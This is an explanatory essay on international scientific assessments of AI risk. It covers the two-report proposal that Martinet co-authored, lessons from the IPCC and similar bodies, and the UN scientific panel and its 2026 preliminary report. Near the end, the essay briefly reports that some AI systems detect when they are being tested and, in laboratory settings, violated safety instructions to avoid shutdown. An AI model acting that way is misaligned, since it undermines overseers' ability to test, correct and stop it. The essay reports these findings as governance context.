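# Charles Martinet on international scientific assessments of AI risk

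## Charles Martinet and the international reports on AI risk

Charles Martinet is a French researcher who works on the international governance of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. He holds posts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, and at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris think tank concerned with major risks from AI. In 2024, soon after governments began to commission reports on these risks, he and 23 co-authors published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024). They argued for two reports, a broad one that the United Nations would produce together with governments and a separate yearly one by independent scientists on advanced AI alone.

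Martinet's published biographies differ because his posts have changed. When the paper came out in August 2024, he was a research affiliate at AIGI and a summer fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation. By January 2025, according to the biographical note in Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, he was Head of Policy at CeSIA and was taking part as an independent expert in developing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A later, undated profile, OECD's *Charles Martinet*, describes his work on the code in the past tense and gives him a larger role in Oxford, coordinating AIGI's international governance workstream. Before these posts, he worked at the European Parliament's directorate-general for external policies and at the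 French economics ministry. He has a master's degree in international governance and diplomacy from Sciences Po Paris, and most of his writing on AI is also about institutions and diplomacy.

### What a scientific assessment is for

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts synthesise existing research for governments, without running new studies. They judge how reliable the findings are and set out where researchers agree and disagree.

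The usual reason for commissioning a scientific assessment jointly is that governments negotiate badly when each starts from its own description of the problem. Pouget and colleagues write that a shared scientific understanding does not guarantee cooperation, but that progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks depended on having one. Their examples support roughly that claim, but not a stronger one, because scientific bodies and international policy developed together in all three fields, which makes it hard to tell how much the science did by itself.

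International assessments of AI risk may be valuable partly because they establish agreement on what nobody knows. The OECD's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* explained in autumn 2024 that AI research had no accepted method of long-term forecasting, and that expert estimates of when systems would reach a given level of performance could differ by decades or centuries. Given this uncertainty, a government may fear doing too much as well as too little, and a report that sets out the limits of present knowledge at least gives it a defensible starting point.

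Assessments of this kind are supposed to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, meaning that they address the questions policymakers face without telling them what to do. An assessment could report, for example, that current tests often miss a dangerous capability in a model, but it would not recommend that governments ban models that fail the tests or license the companies that make them. Pouget and colleagues, who use "policy-neutral" instead of "non-prescriptive", argued that this restraint protects the scientists' credibility and keeps the report out of international disputes. The protection is incomplete because somebody still has to choose the topics. They recognised that a report confined to the risks of advanced AI can look like a decision that those risks matter most, even if it recommends nothing.

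### The reports under way in mid-2024

One international assessment already existed in draft. In November 2023 the UK government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and, with support from 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it. His team presented an interim version at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and had to finish the full report by a third summit, in Paris in February 2025. The interim report covered the growing capabilities of advanced systems, technical methods for testing them and reducing their risks, and the main types of risk, from malicious use to effects on society. According to its French edition, *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l’IA avancée*, 75 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries,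 the EU and the UN. The writers, led by Bengio, were collectively free to decide the content. Their original mandate ran for one year, but the series has continued, most recently with Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The UN's assessment was still a paragraph in a negotiating text. Member states were working on a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they expected to adopt that September, and recent drafts promised an International Scientific Panel on AI with the task of assessing AI risks every year. The UN's own expert advisory body on AI had recommended something similar. Important details remained open, among them how far governments would take part in the writing. (The panel that the General Assembly eventually created in August 2025 has 40 members and, as the United Nations' *Panel Members* shows, Bengio as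 one of its two chairs.)

Pouget and colleagues considered Bengio's interim report the most significant step so far toward a global understanding of risks from advanced AI, and noted that the team had little time and money to produce it. They also identified four limitations.

The first was scope. The report covered only advanced, general-purpose AI, which left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, though these were already having large effects on societies. It also dealt only with risks, although many countries and companies care at least as much about the benefits. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel published a brief dissent along these lines, expressing concern that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". This was the only dissent among more than thirty nominees, but the authors expected similar frustration from many governments that worry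 more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, including France and China as well as poorer countries.

Participation was another weakness. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK alone set the procedures, which gave Bengio full editorial control. Finally, the writers relied on published sources they judged to be of high quality, including some that had not been peer-reviewed, since much of the important research on advanced AI appears outside journals. But the process had no way to hear from the public or use classified or proprietary data, so the report left out what companies knew about their own systems but had not released.

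The authors regarded these limits as inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project, and fixing them all at once would be difficult. Covering more topics and countries would slow the report and give governments more to disagree about, while getting better access to company data would require working closely and confidentially with a few firms. Bengio's editorial control was partly a strength, since it helped leave the writers free to reach their own conclusions. The authors wanted scientists to keep that control in future editions, but as an international group working under rules that did not come from a single government.

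### The July 2024 workshop and the question of authorship

The paper came out of a closed workshop that AIGI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held in July 2024. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, which allows them to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. Carnegie published the paper on 27 August. Its lead authors were Hadrien Pouget, then at Carnegie, and Claire Dennis, of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Jon Bateman of Carnegie and Robert Trager, co-director of AIGI, were core contributors and did much to make the workshop happen. The remaining twenty names, including Martinet's, are in roughly alphabetical order, so his place in the list doesn't indicate what he contributed.

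Some of the authors were close to the report they were assessing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, had helped write it. This gave the group useful knowledge of how the process had worked. It may also have inclined them to favour continuing it, which was one of their recommendations.

A disclaimer near the top of the paper states that, with so many authors, "authorship does not imply agreement with every point". Because Martinet put his name to the paper, it is reasonable to take him as broadly sympathetic to the case for two reports, but not to credit him with a particular judgement in it, such as the ranking of one possible host organisation above another. He may have argued against such a judgement in the workshop, but outsiders would not know because it was held under the Chatham House rule.

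Martinet has no known interviews or articles about the UN Scientific Panel or Bengio's report. CeSIA's recent public positions concern other matters. Its *Attachez vos ceintures* describes an open letter on enforcing the AI Act that the think tank signed with Bengio and others. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CeSIA criticised the Paris Call, a set of safety promises signed by several large AI companies, as too weak. Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, does not necessarily share these positions.

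The best evidence of his thinking is probably the January 2025 memo on the AI summits. It has thirty authors and a similar disclaimer, but it lists Martinet as one of four primary authors, who contributed most to its direction and content. Velasco and colleagues wanted the summits to keep advanced AI as their core subject. A small group of leading AI countries would govern it together with the major companies, while a second track would let many more countries discuss how AI could serve the public interest. Annual summits would alternate with smaller interim meetings, where the core group would review technical progress and discuss an interim "State of the Science" report. The memo also called for regular engagement with the UN to make the summits more legitimate. Like the 2024 paper, it separates fast, specialised work on advanced AI from a broader and more inclusive process, then tries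 to connect the two. Since Martinet helped to lead the memo, one can attribute that general preference to him with more confidence than any detail of the earlier paper.

He has also written about AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. In November 2025 he co-authored a blueprint for countries to build advanced AI together, which deals only indirectly with assessing the risks of AI.

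### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., March 2025) comes closer to explaining why governments should share the work of understanding AI risk. The paper, written by sixteen people including Martinet and several researchers from Chinese institutions, borrows the concept of a public good from economics. Nobody can be shut out of the benefits of a public good, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. A stable climate qualifies. Ocean fish stocks do not, because a fish that one fleet catches is lost to the rest, and neither does a satellite network, because its operator can turn customers away.

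Such goods tend to be undersupplied. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten countries can each spend 3 units on safety research, and that each country's research is worth 1 unit to every one of the ten. Each contribution then costs 3 units and produces 10 units of benefit. But the country that pays gets back only 1, a net loss of 2, and it can benefit from the others' research without paying. If all ten decline to pay for this reason, each misses the net gain of 7 it would have had if everyone had contributed. Blomquist and colleagues saw this free-riding problem among companies as well as states. They argued that rivalry makes it worse, because a government may hold back on safety if it suspects that a competitor is putting money into more powerful systems.

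Scientific understanding of AI's capabilities and risks was one of several candidates for the public good in question. The signatories of *La Déclaration de Manhattan* (2024), a group of AI and technology policy researchers, had emphasised it when they called for a shared global understanding of AI and cited Bengio's interim report. Blomquist and colleagues left open whether such knowledge is the good itself or a tool for supplying another good, safety. A published assessment fits the definition either way, since anyone can read it and no reader uses it up. The material that goes into it fits the definition less well, because companies can withhold their test results and relatively few institutions and regions have the expertise to interpret them.

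The theory also allows for exceptions to free-riding. If a good matters enough to one or a few countries, they may provide it whatever the others do; the economist Mancur Olson called them a "privileged group". Blomquist and colleagues applied the idea to great powers that might set safety standards for their own reasons. The UK's part in the interim report looks like another example, since one government supported the work and everyone else could read the result. The drawback was that the UK also wrote the rules.

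Much of the paper discusses the drawbacks of treating safety as a public good. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build advanced AI may find it easier to avoid theirs. A non-prescriptive assessment can only partly address this worry, because it can describe where risks come from but cannot include instructions to reduce them.

Another difficulty is that safety research overlaps with capability research. Better methods for interpreting a model's internal workings may help overseers, but they may also help developers build more powerful systems, so a state with rivals will hesitate to share them. Other work, such as protocols for testing models or responding to incidents, is easier to separate from capability research. The problem is fairly mild for a report that synthesises published research, but it becomes more serious if the writers want unpublished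 results from companies or governments.

The last major objection concerns fairness. Developing countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their growth, much as some saw limits on emissions. The language of global goods has at times served to spread the burden of a problem evenly among countries that had contributed to it very unequally. Blomquist and colleagues took this complaint seriously and rejected the idea that promises of future abundance from AI could settle it. They offered a research agenda rather than policy recommendations, and one of its questions is how far calling something a global public good has ever led countries to act together.

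## The climate panel as a model and the case for two reports

An ideal assessment of AI would appear every year, cover every important issue, use the latest evidence and win acceptance from governments everywhere. Pouget and colleagues argued that no single organisation could do all of this, because the aims conflict. They looked to older scientific bodies for guidance, above all the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988.

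### Conflicting aims

Adding the benefits of AI to a report on its risks might win over governments that fear missing out, but the UK or the United States might object that the report was diluting the risks. Extra topics can also cause delay. Early in 2025, IPCC members could not agree on the outline of a report on carbon dioxide removal, mainly because of a proposed chapter on removing the gas from oceans, lakes and rivers. Some countries feared harm to the sea, while Saudi Arabia wanted the report to cover every technology that experts recognised. The members settled the dispute that October by dropping the chapter, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025).

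Including more countries also takes time. Most IPCC members want the three main reports of its current assessment published before a review of the Paris Agreement ends in late 2028. Kenya has called a slower timetable a "great equaliser", because a compressed one puts authors and agencies from developing countries at a disadvantage. Vanuatu, a small island state, also appealed to inclusion but opposed delay, saying that late reports would leave countries without the science they need for major negotiations. Some observers doubted that capacity was the real issue, since many poorer countries had not complained about it. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that, after six meetings without a decision, the members agreed a budget for 2027 in December 2026 but put off the timetable until March.

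Peer review makes a report more reliable but less current. A report on advanced AI that used only peer-reviewed papers would often describe systems that companies had already replaced. But accepting other sources can introduce errors. In 2007 the IPCC wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years, a figure it had taken from a report by the conservation group WWF. The error was one of several embarrassments that led the IPCC to change its procedures, according to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*.

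The last conflict is between keeping the experts independent and getting governments to accept the report. Governments are more likely to accept a report they have helped to write, but they may use that role to change its content. In 2014 they nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from an IPCC report. John Broome, a philosopher among the authors, recalled that the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. De Pryck retells the episode in *Governmental Approval*, a study of how governments negotiate IPCC texts.

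### How the IPCC, IPBES and UNSCEAR work

Pouget and colleagues compared three bodies that give governments different amounts of control.

The IPCC's 195 member governments decide whether and when to produce a report, approve an outline of its chapters, and nominate experts to write it. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways of limiting it, and they rely mainly on peer-reviewed papers. Experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The most recent assessment involved 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*.

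The main reports often run to more than 1,000 pages, so the authors also write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for a week, and go through it line by line. If a few delegations object to a sentence, the chair can send them to an informal huddle at the back of the room. If many object, a "contact group" takes over, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The authors check proposed wording against the underlying chapters. De Pryck explains that governments cannot change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are willing to expose the IPCC to severe criticism. If nobody can find a compromise, governments may record their disagreement or agree to delete the sentence.

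The long report goes through a lighter procedure. Governments accept it as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account without discussing it line by line (IPCC, 2024). The whole cycle typically takes five to seven years.

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to adopt this close collaboration between scientists and governments. They thought the negotiations were useful in themselves, because the officials involved also take part in domestic policymaking and other international talks. They also suggested separate working groups, so that countries with little AI development would still find the report relevant. But they admitted that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious. Later imitators had never gained the same influence, and the IPCC itself was struggling with growing politicisation.

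The biodiversity equivalent, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), is more flexible. It forms working groups as needed and dissolves them afterwards, though governments help set the scope of each assessment and approve its summary. Its authors can use government reports, other work that has not been peer-reviewed, and the knowledge of indigenous and local communities. Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an assessment takes about three years. IPBES's flexibility would suit AI, where useful evidence comes in many forms, but Pouget and colleagues thought it had made the platform's work less consistent and less relevant to policy.

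They also said that IPBES typically approves summaries in less detail than the IPCC does. The difference may be modest in practice, because IPBES's guide to producing assessments also provides for contact groups, which revise a summary before the full membership considers it again.

Governments have the least control over the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly established in 1955. They supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but do not approve the text. UNSCEAR reports directly to the General Assembly, which adds to the reports' legitimacy by acknowledging them in resolutions.

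Pouget and colleagues thought this arrangement would work less well for AI. Radiation science is relatively stable, and UNSCEAR avoids the most contentious questions, including the economic benefits of nuclear technology and setting safety standards. Only 31 countries sit on the committee. AI changes quickly, affects economic and security interests, and needs global attention.

The political part of this argument is persuasive. A government that faces large costs from a finding has an easy excuse to reject it if it had no say in the report. But the speed of AI development is a reason against line-by-line approval, which would make it harder for a report to keep up.

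### The proposed division of labour

The two-report proposal would divide the work as follows.

| | UN report | Report on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Scientists together with government representatives | An international group of independent academics |
| Scope | Many risks and benefits of AI, as agreed by governments | Risks of the most capable general-purpose systems |
| How often | Once every several years | At least once a year |
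| What governments may do | Settle the scope and negotiate text, on the IPCC model | Endorse the questions, for example, but not control the answers |

Independence from governments would matter most where the evidence is weakest. Pouget and colleagues wanted the yearly report to include forecasts and scenarios of future AI, which governments could easily politicise if they helped draft them. The scientists would also need to judge unfamiliar kinds of evidence quickly and deal directly with industry, which a UN process covering all of AI would struggle to do in enough depth.

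The UN could in theory produce both reports, with the second organised along the lines of UNSCEAR. Pouget and colleagues advised against this because the wider agenda would stretch its resources and the political report might compromise the scientific one. (Their view of which other organisation should be the host is a separate matter.)

They conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option. They did not explain whether governments would approve this single report. Government approval would probably make it too slow for advanced AI, but without that approval the UN would lose much of what the authors saw as its comparative advantage. The UN has since created a panel that is meant to work independently of governments.

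### Does approval explain the IPCC's influence?

Government approval of a UN report is worth the delay only if it makes governments take the findings more seriously. De Pryck considers the approval of summaries one of the main reasons policymakers see the IPCC as highly legitimate. Once governments have agreed to a statement, others expect them not to dispute it in climate negotiations.

A recent failure at the UN Environment Programme gives some support to this view. In October 2025 governments could not agree on a summary of the programme's flagship report, the Global Environment Outlook, which had not happened since the series began in 1997. Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels, and other countries objected to language on gender, conflict and subsidies, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The programme published the full report without a negotiated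 summary. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), delegates at that December's UN Environment Assembly could not agree on how to refer to the report and left it out of a decision on the programme's strategy. Ministers did welcome its launch in their declaration.

The missing summary may have weakened the report's standing, but the effect is hard to isolate because governments that disliked the findings enough to block a summary would probably have resisted citing them anyway.

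Governments also have not always accepted findings they approved. In 2018 the United States approved an IPCC summary on 1.5°C of warming, but stated for the record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate summit. Approved findings do not necessarily reach legislators, either. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* is about a basic message of the IPCC's work, how soon global emissions need to peak. The UK government had approved the relevant summary.

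The IPCC also has advantages that have little to do with approval. No other publication brings together as much climate research as its reports do, and the UN climate convention, created four years after the panel, gave it a regular audience of negotiators. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, became influential without a comparable process. The UK government alone commissioned it, yet the UN drew on it in its work.

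Approval is therefore probably one of several causes of the IPCC's influence. It helps most when governments later negotiate over the same facts, because it makes those facts harder to dispute again. AI has no global treaty comparable to the climate convention, so a UN report on AI might gain less from approval than IPCC reports do.

### What happens to the text

The fear that governments remove inconvenient findings has some basis. In 2014 they fought over a graph in an IPCC summary that showed greenhouse gas emissions by country income group, and over a paragraph on the effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. Both related to the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Governments kept the income groupings out, and frustrated authors suggested that policymakers had in effect written the summary themselves.

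More recent complaints concern the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report, which combined the findings of its earlier reports. According to Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*, news investigations reported that countries producing fossil fuels and meat had weakened the report's summary, in some cases by making changes that contradicted the scientific evidence.

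The best data on what governments try to change comes from a different document, the IPCC's 2022 summary on limiting climate change, which governments reviewed in writing before the final negotiations. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, counted 4,954 comments from 42 governments and the EU on a 43-page draft, or about 115 per page. They matched the comments to passages and compared them with measures of each country's interests, such as its dependence on oil and the size of its farming sector. Governments commented more on passages that affected them at home. Oil producers and small island states threatened by climate change were especially active.

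These comments do not by themselves show damage to the science. A government may be correcting an error or adding local knowledge, and the authors can reject its request. The summary grew by 28%, from 17,359 words to 22,212, between the versions that Bayer and Crippa compared, so the process did more than cut text. But length is a poor measure of what governments change, because a summary can gain thousands of words of qualifications and examples while losing an important graph. Authors may also leave a finding out of the first draft if they expect governments to reject it, and comparing drafts would not detect that.

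Scientists can sometimes keep a finding in a summary even when powerful governments dislike it. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the idea of a carbon budget, which links warming to the total carbon dioxide emitted over time. It was reportedly the last part of that year's summary to win approval. According to *Changing climate change*, the scientists had expected the dispute and prepared the underlying chapter with particular care.

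When governments remove something from a summary, it can remain in the full report. This safeguard helps specialists more than ministers and journalists, who mostly rely on the summaries. *The Politics of Approval* describes the summaries as the IPCC's most widely circulated products.

A UN report on AI would probably meet similar pressure over passages with obvious commercial or military consequences, such as those on the risks of publishing a powerful model for anyone to download. That is a good reason to have a second report whose text governments do not control. De Pryck cites related proposals from some climate researchers to move the IPCC's most controversial political questions into parallel processes free from government influence.

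Removing governments' right of approval would not make the authors fully independent, however. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, found that the 2022 summary was more likely to incorporate a government's comment when an author of the relevant section worked in that country. They attributed this to career incentives, such as research funding and public appointments, because authors employed directly by governments showed no such favouritism. This explanation is less certain than the pattern, since in a survey experiment, changing the government that had supposedly sent a comment had no effect on how IPCC authors judged it. The researchers thought this was because authors in the experiment decided alone and could not appeal to the full report to justify their choice. If career incentives do matter, they could also affect academics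 writing an independent report on AI.

### The case for a single body

Two reports would make it easier for governments to choose the evidence they prefer. Suppose the yearly report concludes that a new kind of model makes serious cyberattacks much easier, while the UN report, after years of negotiation, calls the evidence mixed. A government that opposes regulation could cite the UN report and note that it never agreed to the other one. Worse, the most alarming findings would tend to appear first in the report that governments had less reason to accept. A single body would give them fewer ways to avoid those findings.

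Two AI assessments could also compete for the same donors and experts while covering some of the same research. In the first half of 2025 the IPCC received 1.2 million Swiss francs in contributions, against spending of 2.9 million for the year, and the United States, historically its largest funder, had paid nothing. Oweke, who represented a group of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says UN agencies already compete for responsibility over AI as donors cut back.

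Pouget and colleagues had answers to much of this. The reports would have different purposes, and the UN would try not to repeat work already under way in other international processes. The two organisations would coordinate, and the UN would use the yearly report as one source for its broader work. It could not be the only source, because countries that felt excluded from it might then reject the UN report as well. Pouget and colleagues also expected that the UN would find it difficult to ignore an independent report of high enough quality.

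Coordination between the two organisations is a reasonable answer to the worry about duplication, provided that somebody funds both reports. It is a less convincing answer to the worry about selective use, because a government can still quote whichever report suits it. But governments can also quote selectively from a single report, and if they negotiated its text, there may be no independent account to compare it with.

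The IPCC's deadlock strengthens the argument for a separate yearly report on AI, which could still appear while governments argued over the UN's, but it also makes the proposed UN report look harder to achieve. In December 2026 Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's physical science group, said the panel could continue its work, but "under very difficult conditions". A new UN process built on the same model would need many of the same governments to agree on a technology that changes much faster than the climate.

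## Should governments approve what the scientists write?

The 2024 paper proposed that government representatives help write the UN's report and negotiate its text. Eight months later, while member states were discussing the design of the UN panel, another AIGI proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), gave governments a smaller role. States would be able to register disagreement and occasionally change the wording, but not delay a report by contesting it sentence by sentence. Martinet did not co-write the later proposal, though Trager had worked on both.

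### A council with limited powers

Under this plan, a committee of 15 to 20 experts would write an annual report. The committee would exclude anyone who currently worked for a government or a company, or earned significant consulting fees from one. Four working groups of outside specialists would supply the material, covering AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts on economies and societies, access to the technology, and its uses in development. Each group could include up to three people with ties to industry, to keep the panel's information up to date.

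The General Assembly would elect 40 states to a council, which would approve the choice of experts and the final report. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote. Changing the experts' words would take a two-thirds vote.

If all 40 states vote under the two-thirds rule, 27 must agree to change a sentence, so 14 can block the change. Under consensus, a single objecting state can hold up the text. Suppose the experts write that current safeguards on a type of model are easy to remove, and 13 states object. Under the two-thirds rule, the sentence stays and the 13 can add footnotes. Under consensus, the sentence's defenders have to persuade all 13 or agree to rewrite it.

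The rule protects the experts less well against large groups of states. Twenty-seven states could overrule the committee and remove a finding, whereas governments in the IPCC need the authors' consent. The council would also have to approve the whole report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could block the report even though they would be too few to change a sentence in it. Morse and colleagues did not explain what would happen if they did. Much of the evidence would still be public, because the working groups would already have published their own reports, but experts who expected objections might soften the annual report in advance.

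Morse and colleagues thought some political involvement was worthwhile because governments that support a report will give it more publicity and influence. They rejected consensus because a yearly report leaves little time for it. They cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, which has a board of 35 states and uses two-thirds votes for important matters. But that board approves safety standards, and voting is a much more sensible way to choose a standard than to decide what the evidence shows.

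### What the General Assembly adopted

Member states gave themselves no vote on the text. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to offer the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they can publish shorter briefs in between. Military AI is outside their remit. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends members, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality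 or an affiliation. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

The resolution contains no procedure for governments to approve the text. It doesn't expressly forbid one, but the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel describes its findings as "not subject to UN review or approval".

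| | 2024 paper's UN report | Morse and colleagues | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Scientists together with government representatives | 15 to 20 experts, using material from four working groups | 40 experts in a personal capacity |
| Governments' power over the text | Negotiate it, on the IPCC model | Add footnotes, change wording by a two-thirds vote, approve the whole | None |
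| How often | Once every several years | Every year, with updates from the working groups | Every year, with extra briefs |

The resolution therefore goes further than either proposal in keeping governments away from the text. But it is more lenient about companies than Morse and colleagues, who would have barred AI company employees from the committee that writes the report. Such employees can sit on the UN panel once they disclose their jobs. This is odd, because Oweke recalls that nearly all governments agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies.

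Some of the AI panel's freedom came from disagreement among governments. The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states that sets their rules on drafting, decisions and conflicts of interest. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on such rules for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own.

Governments also kept some indirect power over the panel. The UN General Assembly gave it no new budget, so the panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. At its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's mandate. If the panel angered enough governments, they could end it even without changing what it wrote.

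Governments will still negotiate, but after the scientists have published. The same resolution set up an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its report. The chairs of the 2027 meeting are to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings" about priorities. This keeps negotiation out of the science, but it also means that no government has to accept a finding before negotiations begin.

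### The vote on the members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states recorded no vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

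Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* also quotes her saying "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The panel cannot make rules or prescribe policy, so the complaint about dictating fits it poorly. But the broader objection was to the UN's involvement, and giving governments the right to approve the text would probably not have resolved it. If approval had required consensus, a US delegation that rejected the panel's existence could have blocked its reports. The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote six months earlier, and two of the panel's members are American.

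### A report in four months

The panel has 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, its members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They published a report on 1 July, which they called preliminary because they had little time. Their first full annual report is due in 2027.

At a General Assembly briefing on 19 June, the co-chairs explained how the members had worked (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members formed seven working groups, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. They spent three days together in Madrid in April and otherwise met online, more than 60 times in all. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, took urgent editorial decisions. At the end, each member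 could accept or reject the complete text. A member's disagreement could be noted in the report but could not stop publication, and no member rejected the text.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is mainly about general-purpose AI. It describes very fast progress. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and one study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Testing methods have not kept up. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the data that governments see. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

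The panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may not have firm evidence of a harm until it is too late to act on it.

Much of the rest is about who benefits from AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. People use more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of them. Other parts cover health, education, jobs, human rights and child safety.

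Bengio told the Assembly that the panel does not make recommendations, because they would quickly politicise it. The report mostly follows this rule but sometimes comes close to giving advice. For example, it calls for "proactive investment" to help countries whose languages and cultures AI serves badly, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help.

Neutral language can also involve a judgement. Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it, and that governments might carry this omission into their policies. He has a point about the definition, which describes machines that "perceive, learn and act", but his criticism is less fair to the report as a whole, which explains that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards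 and release. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

### What governments wanted from it

The panel prepared the report for the first Global Dialogue, which Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments had set out their expectations at the June briefing, where the United States did not speak. Almost all the governments that spoke welcomed the panel, and none asked for a right to approve its text.

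Governments disagreed about what the panel was for. The Group of 77 asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones. Switzerland said that drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role, and India warned it against prescribing policy. India also did not want the panel to focus solely on risks, while France urged the members not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Russia wanted the work to serve mainly the interests of the "global majority" and to stay away from military uses. It also asked how humans could keep oversight of AI systems that help to build their successors.

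If governments had negotiated the text, these disagreements would have been part of the drafting, and four months would have been far too short. But the speakers' praise is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it seems, because they had not yet read the report. They were endorsing an institution and had not accepted any of the report's findings.

### Dilution and legitimacy

The 2024 paper warned that if experts alone led a UN process, its broad agenda would dilute the material on AI risk, and it would lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The preliminary report gives limited support to the worry about dilution. Its main text covers seven fields in about 36 pages, with roughly one page on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with little supervision. Bengio acknowledged that the report covers self-improving AI only very briefly and said the question deserved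 more.

The need for agreement also made the report more cautious. Ressa told governments that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that they should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She used stronger language in the press release from the United Nations (2026), where she described the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" as too high. A smaller group of specialists might have included more of the contested evidence, and so might the same 40 scientists if they had used the report to set out their disagreements.

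The panel did not play down advanced AI. In its summary, it warns of catastrophic outcomes and of systems that humans may not control, and some critics thought it gave these subjects too much attention. Its broad agenda mostly reduced the depth of the analysis.

Ressa said the panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, for its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. The 2024 paper had proposed that the UN use a separate yearly report in this way. The preliminary report is therefore a poor test of what a UN panel could do on advanced AI without a specialised assessment to draw on.

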